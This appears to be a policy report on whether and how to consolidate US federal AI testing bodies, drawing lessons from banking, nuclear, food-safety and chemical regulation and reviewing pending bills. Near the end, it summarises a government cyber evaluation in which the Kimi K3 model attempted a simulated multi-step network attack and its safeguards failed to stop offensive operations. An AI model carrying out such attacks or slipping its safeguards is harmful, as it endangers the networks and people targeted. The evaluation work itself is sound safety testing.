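The GSA said that August that it had cut authorization times from over a year to about five weeks, and credited the new process (GSA, 2025). That can't be the whole explanation, because only 13 of the 144 approvals in fiscal year 2025 came through 20x. FedRAMP had also moved nearly all its staff to the backlog and narrowed its final review, so reviewers now checked that agencies had enough information to judge the risk instead of trying to remove all risk themselves.

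Former FedRAMP workers told ProPublica that the programme had become little more than a rubber stamp. The GSA replied that it had stronger oversight than before. FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, the same amount Congress gave CAISI for 2026. The published figures measure the speed of reviews but not how many flaws they miss, so they can't show which side is right.

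The 20x process became widely available in June 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), but no service received a full certificate in Class C, one of four new levels, until November. Since May, FedRAMP has issued "certifications" rather than "authorizations", after a proposal to separate its own label from each agency's decision to use a service.

That distinction would suit AI testing. CAISI could certify a result, such as how often a model resists a set of attacks, without deciding for the Department of Veterans Affairs whether the model is good enough to answer questions about benefits. FedRAMP put ChatGPT on its list of priority services in 2025, but its approval wouldn't settle that question either, because it reviews the security of the cloud service and not the quality of the chatbot's advice.

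### How AI models differ from encryption modules

A module's certificate is useful for years because encryption changes slowly. Leading AI companies release a new model about every two months. If a review took 348 days, the certificate would be accurate but almost useless, because five newer models would have come out by then.

FedRAMP has faced a milder version of this problem. A company sometimes has to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a repaired version that nobody has validated. FedRAMP generally prefers the repaired version. Its current rules, in *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), accept updates to validated modules, but an October note clarifies that this doesn't cover new algorithms introduced by an update.

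Agencies could adopt a similar rule for AI, letting a developer repair a safeguard without a full retest but requiring one for a new ability. An encryption company knows when it has added an algorithm, but an AI developer may train a model to write better software and find out later that it has also become better at breaking into computers. Someone would therefore have to run at least a short test after every substantial update to learn whether the model had gained a new ability.

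Module testing also depends on agreement about what to test. Every laboratory works from the same requirements, so two competent laboratories should reach the same answer, and the government can check their work. Frontier models have no comparable set of shared requirements. Microsoft and FedRAMP argued for years about how to draw a diagram, so an IVO and a developer could also disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

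The history of NIST and the NSA is more relevant to AI than their testing procedures are. Under EO 14409 the NSA decides which models are dangerously good at hacking, and it still has mixed motives. Because it breaks into foreign computers, it could want a powerful hacking model for its own use, or prefer to keep quiet about a flaw that the model has found. No public evidence shows that this has affected its AI testing. But NIST had no evidence of a trapdoor in 2006 either, and the reviewers still concluded that it should have refused to rely on the NSA's good faith.

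CAISI would therefore need enough experts of its own to challenge an NSA result, even if the NSA did most of the testing for hacking. Researchers outside the government can't check the NSA's AI benchmark because it is classified. They could check Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006, and they found both of its faults, because NIST had to publish the method for anyone to use it.

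## What merging, splitting and pooling did in banking, nuclear power, food safety and chemical testing

Four cases can show what happens when the government rearranges overlapping agencies, unlike the history of NIST and the NSA, which kept separate jobs in computer security for decades. In banking, Congress abolished one of several supervisors, and in nuclear power it split one agency in two. It left food inspection divided between two departments, despite repeated proposals to merge the work. The agencies that regulate chemicals kept their separate powers but began to share a testing programme.

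### Two examiners for the same bank

An American bank can choose its supervisor by choosing its charter, the licence it operates under. A national charter puts the bank under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury. A state charter puts it under both a state banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Until 2011 the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), also in the Treasury, supervised savings banks, known as thrifts.

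This choice makes supervisors hard to compare. If one supervisor's banks get better grades, it may be lenient, or it may attract healthier banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by comparing the grades that state and federal examiners gave the same state-chartered banks. After the Riegle Act of 1994, the examiners began taking turns at these banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. Because the timetable didn't depend on how a bank was doing, a lasting gap between the two sets of grades would come from the examiners, not the banks.

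The study covers 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. Examiners grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, loan quality, management, earnings, cash and exposure to market changes. Federal examiners graded the same bank 0.095 points worse on average, equivalent to grading about one bank in ten a full point worse. Grades seldom change, so even this gap is about a third of the standard deviation of a single bank's grade over time. The gap was widest for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

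The counts of changed grades show the same pattern:

| Change of grade | By federal examiners | By state examiners | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 3,665 | 2,281 | 62% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 1,886 | 844 | 69% |
| Upgrades | 1,332 | 1,619 | 45% |

The paper's abstract says federal examiners downgrade banks "almost twice as frequently". Based on the counts, the ratio is 1.6 for all downgrades and 2.2 for the serious ones.

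To judge which examiners were right, Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks. Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits, but they didn't slow their lending. More banks failed in states where the gap in leniency between state and federal examiners was wide. A bank was also more likely to get into severe trouble if its state examiners had been much more lenient than its federal ones. An increase of one standard deviation in that gap raised the likelihood by 40 per cent.

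The state examiners were most lenient when local unemployment was high, and some of their departments were short of money and trained staff. The researchers found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of getting jobs there.

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents state supervisors, objected strongly to an early draft of the study (CSBS 2012). It argued that state and federal examiners share their findings and often work together, so a grade can't usually be credited to one side. But such sharing should narrow the gap between state and federal grades, and the result held when the researchers left out the larger banks that both sides examine jointly.

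The association's other objection, which is harder to answer, was that a harsher grade is not necessarily the correct one. It also thought state examiners' local knowledge usefully balanced the federal view. A harsh grade is a false alarm if the bank is sound, and nobody has an independent measure of how sound each bank was. The later failures suggest that the state grades were often too lenient, but a struggling local economy could have led to both lenient grades and failures. The researchers also seem to have become more cautious. The 2013 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* says that inconsistency "adversely impacts" regulation, while the published version says only that it "may".

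### What alternating examinations gave up

Congress introduced the rotation to reduce paperwork. Previously, a state-chartered bank could face both a state and a federal examination in the same year, which is close to duplication in GAO's strict sense. Under the rotation, state and federal examiners accepted each other's work in alternate cycles. AI testing agencies would have a similar arrangement if they took turns testing new versions of a model and relied on each other's results for the versions they didn't test.

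Agarwal and colleagues compared the banks that began rotating with similar national banks and thrifts, whose supervision hadn't changed. Over the next two years, the rotating banks had lower expenses and slightly higher profits. They also got better grades, reported fewer bad loans and held a little less capital. Reciprocity probably saved money, but it also made supervision more lenient, because the tougher examiner came half as often.

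The comparison depends on the assumption that when both examiners came every year, the tougher one's view prevailed. That is plausible, but the researchers couldn't observe it directly. If it is right, reciprocity works best between testers who are about equally strict. When one is more lenient, the agencies save the cost of a test but rely on the more lenient tester's judgement.

### Washington Mutual and the supervisor that had to ask permission

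Washington Mutual, a thrift with $307 billion in assets, became the largest bank failure in American history on September 25, 2008. The OTS was its main supervisor. The FDIC insured its deposits and had back-up authority to examine it, so the bank formally had two supervisors.

OTS examiners spent 17,285 hours at the bank in 2003 and over 31,000 in 2007, and they repeatedly found careless lending and weak controls. Yet the agency gave the bank a grade of 2, which means "fundamentally sound", every year from 2001 to 2007, according to testimony by the Treasury's inspector general (Thorson 2010, *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson*). The OTS also relied largely on the bank's managers to report whether they had fixed the problems. More hours of testing by an AI testing body similarly won't help if nobody acts on the results.

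Fees may explain some of the OTS's leniency. Washington Mutual provided as much as 15 per cent of the agency's revenue, and a thrift could leave by changing its charter. Agarwal and colleagues recount, from the official inquiry into the crisis, that Countrywide, another large mortgage lender, moved to the OTS by becoming a thrift in 2007. It did so after the OCC had looked harder at its property appraisals and the Federal Reserve had criticised a risky type of mortgage. Neither example proves that the OTS went easy on banks to keep their fees, but it had an obvious reason to do so.

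The FDIC did see the danger. Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) explains why that made so little difference:

- The FDIC's own rules tied insurance premiums to the OTS's grades, so its worries didn't raise the bank's premium.
- It needed the OTS's permission to read the bank's files on site.
- To get permission it had to show that the bank was high-risk, which was what it wanted the files for.
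- It could have taken enforcement action itself, but the procedure was so long that it didn't try.

The OTS eventually let the FDIC examine the bank but limited which home loan files it could review. In 2008 the FDIC pressed the OTS to give the bank a grade of 4, and the OTS agreed seven days before the bank failed.

This had also happened in 1999, when the FDIC privately lowered its grade for Superior Bank, another thrift under the OTS, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Rating Differences Between the FDIC and Other Primary Federal Regulators* (2002). Superior failed in July 2001.

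In both cases the second supervisor's independent judgement turned out to be better than the first's, which is the benefit redundancy should bring in theory. But the second supervisor lacked the access it needed to support its judgement and a quick way to act on it. A second AI tester would be in a similar position if it had to ask the first for access to the model, or if officials consulted only the first tester's score.

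### The end of the Office of Thrift Supervision

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the main American law passed in response to the financial crisis, abolished the OTS. A year later 670 of its employees moved to the OCC and 95 to the FDIC, and the Federal Reserve took over the supervision of companies that own thrifts. About $282 million of the OTS's own money also moved to the OCC, which could go on using it, so the sum was not a cost of the merger.

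The problems that the official reviewers found mostly affected staff. The OCC wouldn't let former OTS examiners lead the examination of a national bank until they had earned the OCC's own qualification, and it put some of them in a new pay band with a lower ceiling. Two months after the move, the OCC still couldn't estimate when it would finish revising the test for that qualification, according to *Status of the Transfer of Office of Thrift Supervision Functions* (2011), by the Treasury, Federal Reserve and FDIC Offices of Inspector General. Of the 22 transferred employees the reviewers interviewed, seven felt that their new jobs were a step down and five had different duties, though they generally thought the process was fair.

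Legal protections for the transferred staff ran until January 2014, and the Federal Reserve OIG's *Transfer of Office of Thrift Supervision Functions Is Completed* (2014) declared the transfer complete that March. It had taken more than three and a half years from the signing of the law to absorb an agency whose staff did nearly the same work as their new colleagues. Congress could move CAISI's much smaller staff more quickly. But AI specialists can easily find other work, so the centre might lose more of its people over a few months of doubt about pay and rank than the OCC lost over the thrift examiners' troubles.

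The reviewers checked that the agencies had followed the law and treated staff fairly, but they didn't examine whether the merger made thrifts safer. There is some reason to doubt that it fixed the underlying problem, because the OCC had the same problem. By April 2010 the Treasury's inspector general, Thorson, had finished reviews of eight failures under the OTS and nine under the OCC. He testified that both agencies had frequently spotted the early warning signs and then acted too late.

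Banks can also still choose their supervisor. Agarwal and colleagues mention reports that many small banks switched to state charters after the OTS was merged into the OCC. Dodd-Frank closed the supervisor with the worst reputation and left the others in place. The heads of the OCC, the FDIC and the credit union supervisor were due before a House committee in June 2026, together with the Federal Reserve's supervision chief (Heltman 2026, *Bank prudential regulators House testimony*). The latest consolidation is within a single agency, the Federal Reserve, which announced in October that it would regroup its bank supervision into five regions (Berry 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*).

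### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress took the opposite approach to nuclear power. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had two civilian jobs: helping companies build nuclear plants and making sure the plants were safe. Both jobs required much of the same knowledge, so there was a practical case for keeping them together, especially while few people outside the commission understood reactors.

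Bad safety findings hurt the Atomic Energy Commission's other job, promoting nuclear power. In 1957 it published an estimate that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people. An update in the mid-1960s pointed to much higher numbers, partly because reactors had become larger. The commission chose not to publish the update, and the working papers came out only in 1973. At the commission's long public hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972, scientists from its own laboratories questioned whether the systems would work as it assumed.

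By then many people had stopped believing the commission's assurances, even some that were probably sound. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000) describes promotion and safety as incompatible within one agency and traces how the AEC lost its credibility. That loss also hurt the industry, because approval from a distrusted regulator doesn't reassure people.

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety in January 1975. Research and promotion went to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Energy Department in October 1977, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Energy Department.

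The same law also moved much of the energy research scattered across the government, including work from the Interior Department, into the new research administration. So the act combined programmes with shared goals and separated those whose goals conflicted. That seems a better guide for AI testing than a general preference for more or fewer agencies.

The law that separated the two jobs gave the national laboratories to the research side and required that side to supply research to the NRC. The NRC has paid the laboratories for safety studies ever since. This saved the cost of building a second set of laboratories, but it also meant that the NRC depended on the promoter's laboratories for some of its evidence.

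NRC (2014) credits the separation with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry". But the NRC was created by that separation, so it is not a neutral judge, and the early evidence was unfavourable. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found signs that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator, which isn't very surprising, since many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC. The President's Commission also concluded that the NRC lacked the "organizational and management capabilities" to pursue safety effectively, and recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. The NRC kept its five commissioners, though a reorganisation in 1980 gave the chairman more power.

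Independence had removed a conflict of interest without making the regulator competent. It may also have biased the regulator toward caution, because an agency responsible only for safety gets blame for accidents but little credit for plants that open on time. The 2024 ADVANCE Act required the NRC to rewrite its mission so that licensing wouldn't unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

Comparing accidents before and after the split can't show its effect, because serious accidents are too rare and the country had far fewer large reactors in the AEC's time. Better evidence is that the AEC withheld an unwelcome study while it was promoting the industry. CAISI's position is only partly similar. It tests AI for a department that promotes American business, but it doesn't license anything. A testing body can still withhold a report without having licensing power.

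### Catfish and the cost of a third inspector

In food safety, the overlap remains. The Agriculture Department (USDA) inspects meat and poultry, while the FDA is responsible for most other food, so a factory that makes soup with meat and soup with seafood gets inspectors from both. GAO found that in fiscal year 2003, USDA spent $665 million on inspection and enforcement and the FDA spent $219 million. USDA accounted for three-quarters of that spending, although the FDA was responsible for roughly four-fifths of the food supply.

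Much of this imbalance comes from the law. USDA has to inspect every carcass in a slaughterhouse, but the FDA may visit a low-risk food plant only once in several years. A merged agency would inherit both sets of rules and would save little unless Congress rewrote them. GAO has criticised the divided system for decades, but in 2011 it did not expect less fragmentation to bring "significant cost savings", as quoted in Food Safety News' *GAO Would Put Consumers at Risk, Catfish Producers Say* (2011). It did expect that the government could avoid new costs by not dividing the work further.

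The 2008 Farm Bill moved responsibility for catfish from the FDA to USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS). American catfish farmers, who were losing sales to cheaper fish from Vietnam, supported the change. All other seafood stayed with the FDA, and a Commerce Department agency already inspected some seafood plants for a fee.

GAO's *Seafood Safety* (2012) found very little reason for the new programme. FSIS had justified it by the danger of Salmonella but could cite only one outbreak, which had no clear link to catfish. FSIS would require essentially the same plans from processors that the FDA already required. Three agencies could inspect a plant that handled both catfish and other seafood. FSIS also planned to inspect catfish plants continuously, but the FDA and the Commerce Department's inspectors thought this would not make the fish any safer.

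This is about as clear a case of duplication as GAO is likely to find, and even here the price is uncertain:

| Figure | Amount |
|---|---|
| USDA's expected spending on the programme in fiscal years 2011 and 2012 | About $30 million |
| Actual spending on developing it, 2009 to 2011 | $15.4 million |
| FSIS's 2011 estimate of the yearly cost | About $14 million |
| FSIS's estimate of the yearly cost in December 2015 | About $2.6 million |

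The figure for development comes from Food Safety News' *GAO Blasts Moving Catfish from FDA to USDA Jurisdiction*. The two yearly estimates appear in GAO's *Seafood Safety* (2016), which treats both as costs to the government. But in 2012 GAO described the $14 million as a cost to government and industry together, so some of the apparent 81 per cent fall may reflect a change in what FSIS counted. Either way, anyone who had promised Congress that repeal would save $14 million a year would have promised more than five times the later estimate.

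GAO advised Congress every year from 2013 to 2016 to consider repealing the change (GAO, *Additional Questions for the Record*, 2016). Congress instead used the 2014 Farm Bill to make the two agencies coordinate, requiring them to sign an agreement to prevent duplicate inspections. They signed it that April. According to SeafoodSource's *U.S. GAO*, GAO was still dissatisfied because both agencies could inspect a plant that processed catfish and other fish.

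FSIS took over inspection of domestic catfish in March 2016 and of imported catfish in April. It soon turned away imported shipments that contained banned drugs or dyes. This gave the programme's supporters some evidence, although FSIS had used a different hazard to justify the programme. The FDA might have caught these shipments too if Congress had given it the money to test more imports.

GAO stopped asking for repeal of the catfish programme in 2017 because it was already running. GAO instead recommended that the two agencies testing imported fish for drug residues coordinate their test methods and the residue levels they look for. Agencies that test AI could easily end up with different thresholds for the same danger, so that a developer passes one test and fails the other. The catfish dispute also suggests that Congress should settle such overlaps early, because once a programme has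 staff and constituents who value it, even an auditor who thinks it wasteful may stop recommending its closure.

Larger plans for a single food agency have also failed. The Obama and Trump administrations both considered the system fragmented and proposed merging the work into one department. The 2015 Obama proposal chose Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, and the 2018 Trump proposal chose USDA. Congress adopted neither plan.

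Each would have taken an agency away from the congressional committees that oversaw it and the companies that knew how to deal with it. Consumer advocates also distrusted USDA to run all food inspection, because the department promotes the sale of farm products. A merger can therefore create the same conflict between promoting and regulating an industry that splitting the AEC removed.

### Sharing chemical tests without sharing decisions

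In the 1970s several federal agencies needed to know whether chemicals caused cancer. The FDA was concerned with food and drugs, the EPA with air and water, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration with factories. They could all use the same animal study, but each had its own law and its own view of how much risk was acceptable.

Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, dealt with this in 1978 by creating the National Toxicology Program. It pooled testing from health agencies in his department, including the FDA, and gave the regulators seats on its executive committee. No regulator lost any power. A study usually goes through five steps:

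1. A regulator, a company, a union or a member of the public nominates a substance.
2. The programme decides which nominations to study, with advice from the agencies.
3. A laboratory exposes rats and mice for about two years. With 50 animals of each sex at each of three doses, and a comparison group, a full study takes 800 animals.
4. Outside scientists review the draft in public, and the programme grades the evidence from "clear" to "no evidence", or calls the study inadequate.
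5. Each regulator decides under its own law what to do with the result.

Such a study costs millions of dollars, so three agencies can save a good deal by sharing one instead of each running their own. The programme's total savings are unknown because there is no record of which studies the agencies would have repeated without it. By 2018 its series of technical reports had reached nearly 600, including some from an earlier programme at the National Cancer Institute.

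Regulators that share test results can still set different limits. In 2008 the programme reported that a form of chromium in drinking water caused tumours in rats and mice. California set a limit of ten parts per billion for that form in 2014. A court struck the limit down because the state hadn't properly considered whether water suppliers could afford to meet it, and California adopted it again in 2024. The EPA kept its older limit of 100 parts per billion for all forms of chromium together. Both governments had the same evidence, so they disagreed about costs and acceptable risk, as separate regulators are entitled to do.

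A sharper dispute arose over mobile phone radiation, which the FDA nominated for study in 1999. In 2018 the programme reported clear evidence that high exposures caused heart tumours in male rats. The FDA disagreed with the "clear evidence" rating and saw no reason to change the safety limits for people. Because the programme had published its methods and data, outsiders could judge the argument themselves.

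CAISI's taskforce, TRAINS, is the nearest equivalent in AI to the toxicology programme, because it also pools expertise from agencies that keep their own powers. But the toxicology programme publishes a graded report that a regulator has to accept or dispute openly. TRAINS publishes no such report, and an agency can disagree with its findings without anyone outside the government noticing. Some AI results have to stay secret, but the taskforce could still give each participating agency the same written finding and record any dissent.

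Agencies that rely on one study also share its mistakes. The phone study cost about $30 million, three times what Congress gave CAISI for 2026, so no other American agency was likely to repeat it. Researchers in Japan and South Korea later set out to redo part of it. A foreign institute can check an American AI test in the same way, as Britain's does now.

The study was also slow. The final reports came nineteen years after the FDA's request, when most people had already replaced the second- and third-generation phones whose signals were tested on the rats. A shared programme for AI would need to test a new model within weeks, which it could do only if the agencies agreed on the tasks and the grading scale before the model arrived.

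## The proposals to consolidate, and the arguments for and against each

Members of Congress have written three main designs for federal AI testing, and the White House has been developing two more. Each would choose a lead office and mostly leave the others running, rather than merge CAISI, the NSA's testers and the Energy Department's experts into one body.

| Design | Who tests | Who decides what to do about results | What is compulsory for developers | What the public sees | Yearly cost |
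|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI in law, inside NIST (H.R. 9363) | CAISI | Other officials, since CAISI couldn't regulate | Nothing | Whatever the director chooses to publish | $20 million |
| A larger centre in Commerce, outside NIST (Great American AI Act draft) | The centre and licensed private auditors | The attorney general and other agencies | Risk plans, reports and an auditor | Developers' reports and summaries of audits | $100 million, plus fees |
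| An Energy Department programme (S. 2938) | The department, with outside assessors where feasible | Congress, on the department's advice | Taking part, or no release | Nothing guaranteed | Not stated |
| Security agencies in the lead (as in EO 14409) | The NSA, for hacking | The NSA's director, on which models are "covered" | Nothing | Very little | Secret |
| Several testers with one coordinator | The existing agencies | Depends on the coordinator's powers | Nothing new | Depends on each agency | No published estimate |

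None of the three bills is law. Any that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse and would have to be reintroduced to be considered again.

### CAISI in law, inside NIST

H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), appears to have advanced furthest. Representative Jay Obernolte and four colleagues introduced it on June 18, 2026. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 that month, according to its *Full Committee Markup*.

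The bill would mostly write CAISI's current work into law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text that members then amended, would have the commerce secretary set up the centre within 60 days and appoint a director within three months. Testing would stay voluntary. The centre could make agreements for both classified and unclassified tests, which would settle the doubt left by Lutnick's 2025 statement. The committee added three subjects to the centre's work: standards for AI agents, research on how models reach their answers, and the use of AI to automate AI research.

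The bill authorises a modest $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, which Congress would still have to appropriate. That is twice what CAISI got for 2026, but less than the $27 million the administration requested for 2027. A full assessment costs about $1.2 million, so half of the $20 million would pay for eight a year. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer explains that a House rule stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, in this case $20 million.

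He also withdrew an amendment that would have let the centre hire enough technical experts for its work. The bill allows pay up to the vice president's level but says the secretary may appoint "not more than 15 personnel under this subsection". The same subsection contains the general power to hire staff, so the limit could be read literally as covering all staff. Congress presumably meant it only for the specially paid experts, but a centre with roughly 30 technical staff would benefit from explicit wording.

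The clause on duplication requires the centre's director to avoid "unnecessary duplication" only with the AI work that section 22A of the NIST Act assigns to NIST. It doesn't mention the NSA or the Energy Department. It also binds only the centre, so if CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory both wanted to run the same test, CAISI would have to give way. The centre must describe its consultations with other agencies in its yearly report to Congress, but it doesn't have to say whether any duplication remains.

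In the same series of votes, the committee approved several other bills that would give NIST more AI work. One would create a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws, with a national database. Another covers ways to detect AI-generated content, and a third covers how developers document their models. These bills need not duplicate CAISI's work, but the flaw database would record the kind of weakness CAISI looks for, and somebody would have to decide which office handles a report about a frontier model.

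Transformer writes that H.R. 9363 calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Under the bill's text, the commerce secretary "may" conduct one, so a secretary who liked the present arrangement could skip it. The study could consider only other places within the Commerce Department. The whole section expires five years after enactment, which gives Congress a date to reconsider it but also means CAISI would have to justify its existence again while hiring people for long careers.

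### A larger centre outside NIST

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated June 2, would go further. It would have the commerce secretary establish CAISI without placing it in NIST. Transformer reads this as moving CAISI out of NIST but keeping it in the Commerce Department.

The draft authorises $100 million a year for three years, five times as much as H.R. 9363, but that wouldn't buy five times as much testing. The draft lists 27 duties for the centre's director, compared with seven in H.R. 9363. The 27 include licensing private auditors, developing watermarks for AI-generated images and text, studying weak points in the supply of computer chips, and keeping a list of occupations that need AI training. The $100 million must also pay for the draft's reporting and auditing rules.

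Those rules would require a company with a frontier model and revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Frontier developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Penalties could reach $1 million a day for each violation. The draft doesn't require anyone to give the centre a model to test, so access would still depend on voluntary agreements.

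Two of the draft's provisions seem likely to conflict. One forbids any government to use information a company gives the centre to regulate that company's activity. The other requires the centre to refer matters arising from audits to the attorney general for enforcement. A developer could argue that the first provision blocks such referrals, at least when the evidence came from the developer's own files.

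Obernolte and Trahan hadn't introduced the draft by the time Transformer wrote about it in July. A provision overriding state AI laws had alienated most Democrats and left the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress, so the two were trying to pass it in pieces. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, introduced that month, keeps the licensing plan but puts a new under secretary in charge of it instead of CAISI. CAISI has therefore lost the most important new job the draft would have given it, even if the sponsors revive the rest.

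### Compulsory testing at the Energy Department

S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), is the only one of the three proposals that would make federal testing compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the commerce committee the same day. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Every developer of a system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model, its code and its training data.

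A developer that refused to take part could not release its system and would be fined at least $1 million a day. But because the ban depends only on participation, a company that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly in every test, unless some other law stopped it. The bill also doesn't say how long a test may take, or whether the developer must wait for the result. If the department read "participate" to include waiting, a slow programme could delay releases indefinitely. If it didn't, a company might release its model the same day it submitted it for testing.

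The department would give each developer a formal report. It would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. It would also have to prepare options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Energy Department's laboratories already have much of the equipment and expertise for this work. But S. 2938 authorises no particular sum, and 90 days is very little time to hire people who can test a frontier model. The bill has no provisions on CAISI or the NSA. Unless Congress closed or moved their programmes, the bill would add a third body that tests for hacking, even though some supporters might see it as consolidation. A developer could then face the department's compulsory test on top of the two voluntary ones.

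### The security agencies in the lead

EO 14409 already gives the NSA's director the final say on which models have dangerous hacking abilities. Some members of the House have discussed going further and moving CAISI from Commerce to the Energy, Defense or State department, Transformer reported. They worry that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with finding faults in a growing industry's products.

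The main argument for the NSA is its knowledge of real attacks. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, praised its "world-class cybersecurity expertise" in a June letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Keeping the NSA's benchmark secret also makes sense, because an adversary who saw it could work out which attacks the government can and can't detect.

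Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that reason but thinks the drawbacks outweigh it. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. Developers' own staff may not learn how their model scored if they lack clearances. Drug approval and vehicle safety regulation, by contrast, use at least some published criteria or records that outsiders can later examine. Hickok also doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them, which matters because the administration wants other countries to buy American AI.

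The best reply is that the NSA could test for classified threats while CAISI reported on everything that can be public. Budd's letter proposed roughly this, asking the White House to let the two agencies work together and, "to the extent possible", to let CAISI publish. But this division of work protects the public only as long as CAISI is free to publish.

### One coordinator over several testers

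The government could also keep its existing testing bodies and put someone in charge of settling disputes between them. CAISI already does some of this as chair of the TRAINS taskforce, but as a centre inside NIST, it can't order an agency like the NSA to share a result or stop running a test.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, to coordinate his administration's approach to AI (The American Bazaar, *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said it would consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune, *Trump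 names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

A group like that could quickly settle disputes between Commerce and Defense. It could also decide who monitors compliance with the voluntary safety pact that Trump asked leading companies to adopt in September. As of early November, the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor the pact, according to ABC News.

But as director of national intelligence, Clayton heads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA, and so would not be a neutral coordinator if CAISI and the NSA disagreed about a model. The job is also very broad. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reports that it covers domestic technology and economic policy. A cabinet-level group that coordinates policy has little reason to spend time making sure that two teams don't run the same 1,000 hacking tasks.

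### What stopped in June

The case for an independent tester rests heavily on reports that the White House silenced CAISI in June. The Wall Street Journal first reported the order, days after Trump signed EO 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeats the Journal's account that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, but CAISI was to continue testing internally and working with other agencies.

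If the order covered every report, it didn't last. NIST's list of the centre's news, with dates from the individual pages, gives this sequence:

| Publication | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| First DeepSeek evaluation | 2025 | Performance, cost, security, adoption and censorship |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation | After the tests in April 2026 | The model's capabilities |
| *Reported halt* | *June 2026* | |
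| GLM-5.2 assessment | July 17, 2026 | General ability, hacking, safeguards and security |
| Kimi K3 assessment, with Britain | July 23, 2026 | Hacking and safeguards |
| Item on GLM-5.3 | After August 14, 2026 | Another Chinese model |
| Guidance on AI incidents and on "uplift" | After the change of name in September | Methods, not particular models |

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and published it nine days later, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The halt on reports about Chinese models therefore lasted about six weeks at most. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on July 16. The next report, the joint assessment of that model, appeared a week later, before the date by which the company planned to let people download it.

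NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive operations. These findings could help a bank decide whether to use the model.

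However, the newer published findings, on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, don't mention censorship. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* listed it among the dangers of the Chinese models it tested. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, complained about the omission in August and asked Lutnick whether CAISI would still test Chinese models for propaganda, as the administration's own AI Action Plan had told it to (Khanna, 2026).

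The Kimi K3 report may have omitted censorship because it was preliminary and the testers could run only selected hacking tests. That doesn't explain why the GLM-5.2 findings omit it too. CAISI may have stopped testing for censorship, or it may be withholding the results. The action plan asked it to publish such findings only "as appropriate", so either course might comply.

The other gap is in reports on American models, and it predates the halt. The last assessment of an American model on NIST's list appears to be a joint British and American test from late 2024. CAISI has since tested many American models confidentially. The June order may have blocked reports that CAISI planned to publish, but there was no regular series for it to end. NIST's list also has no entry for the May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, months after Commerce removed the section of its page about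 them.

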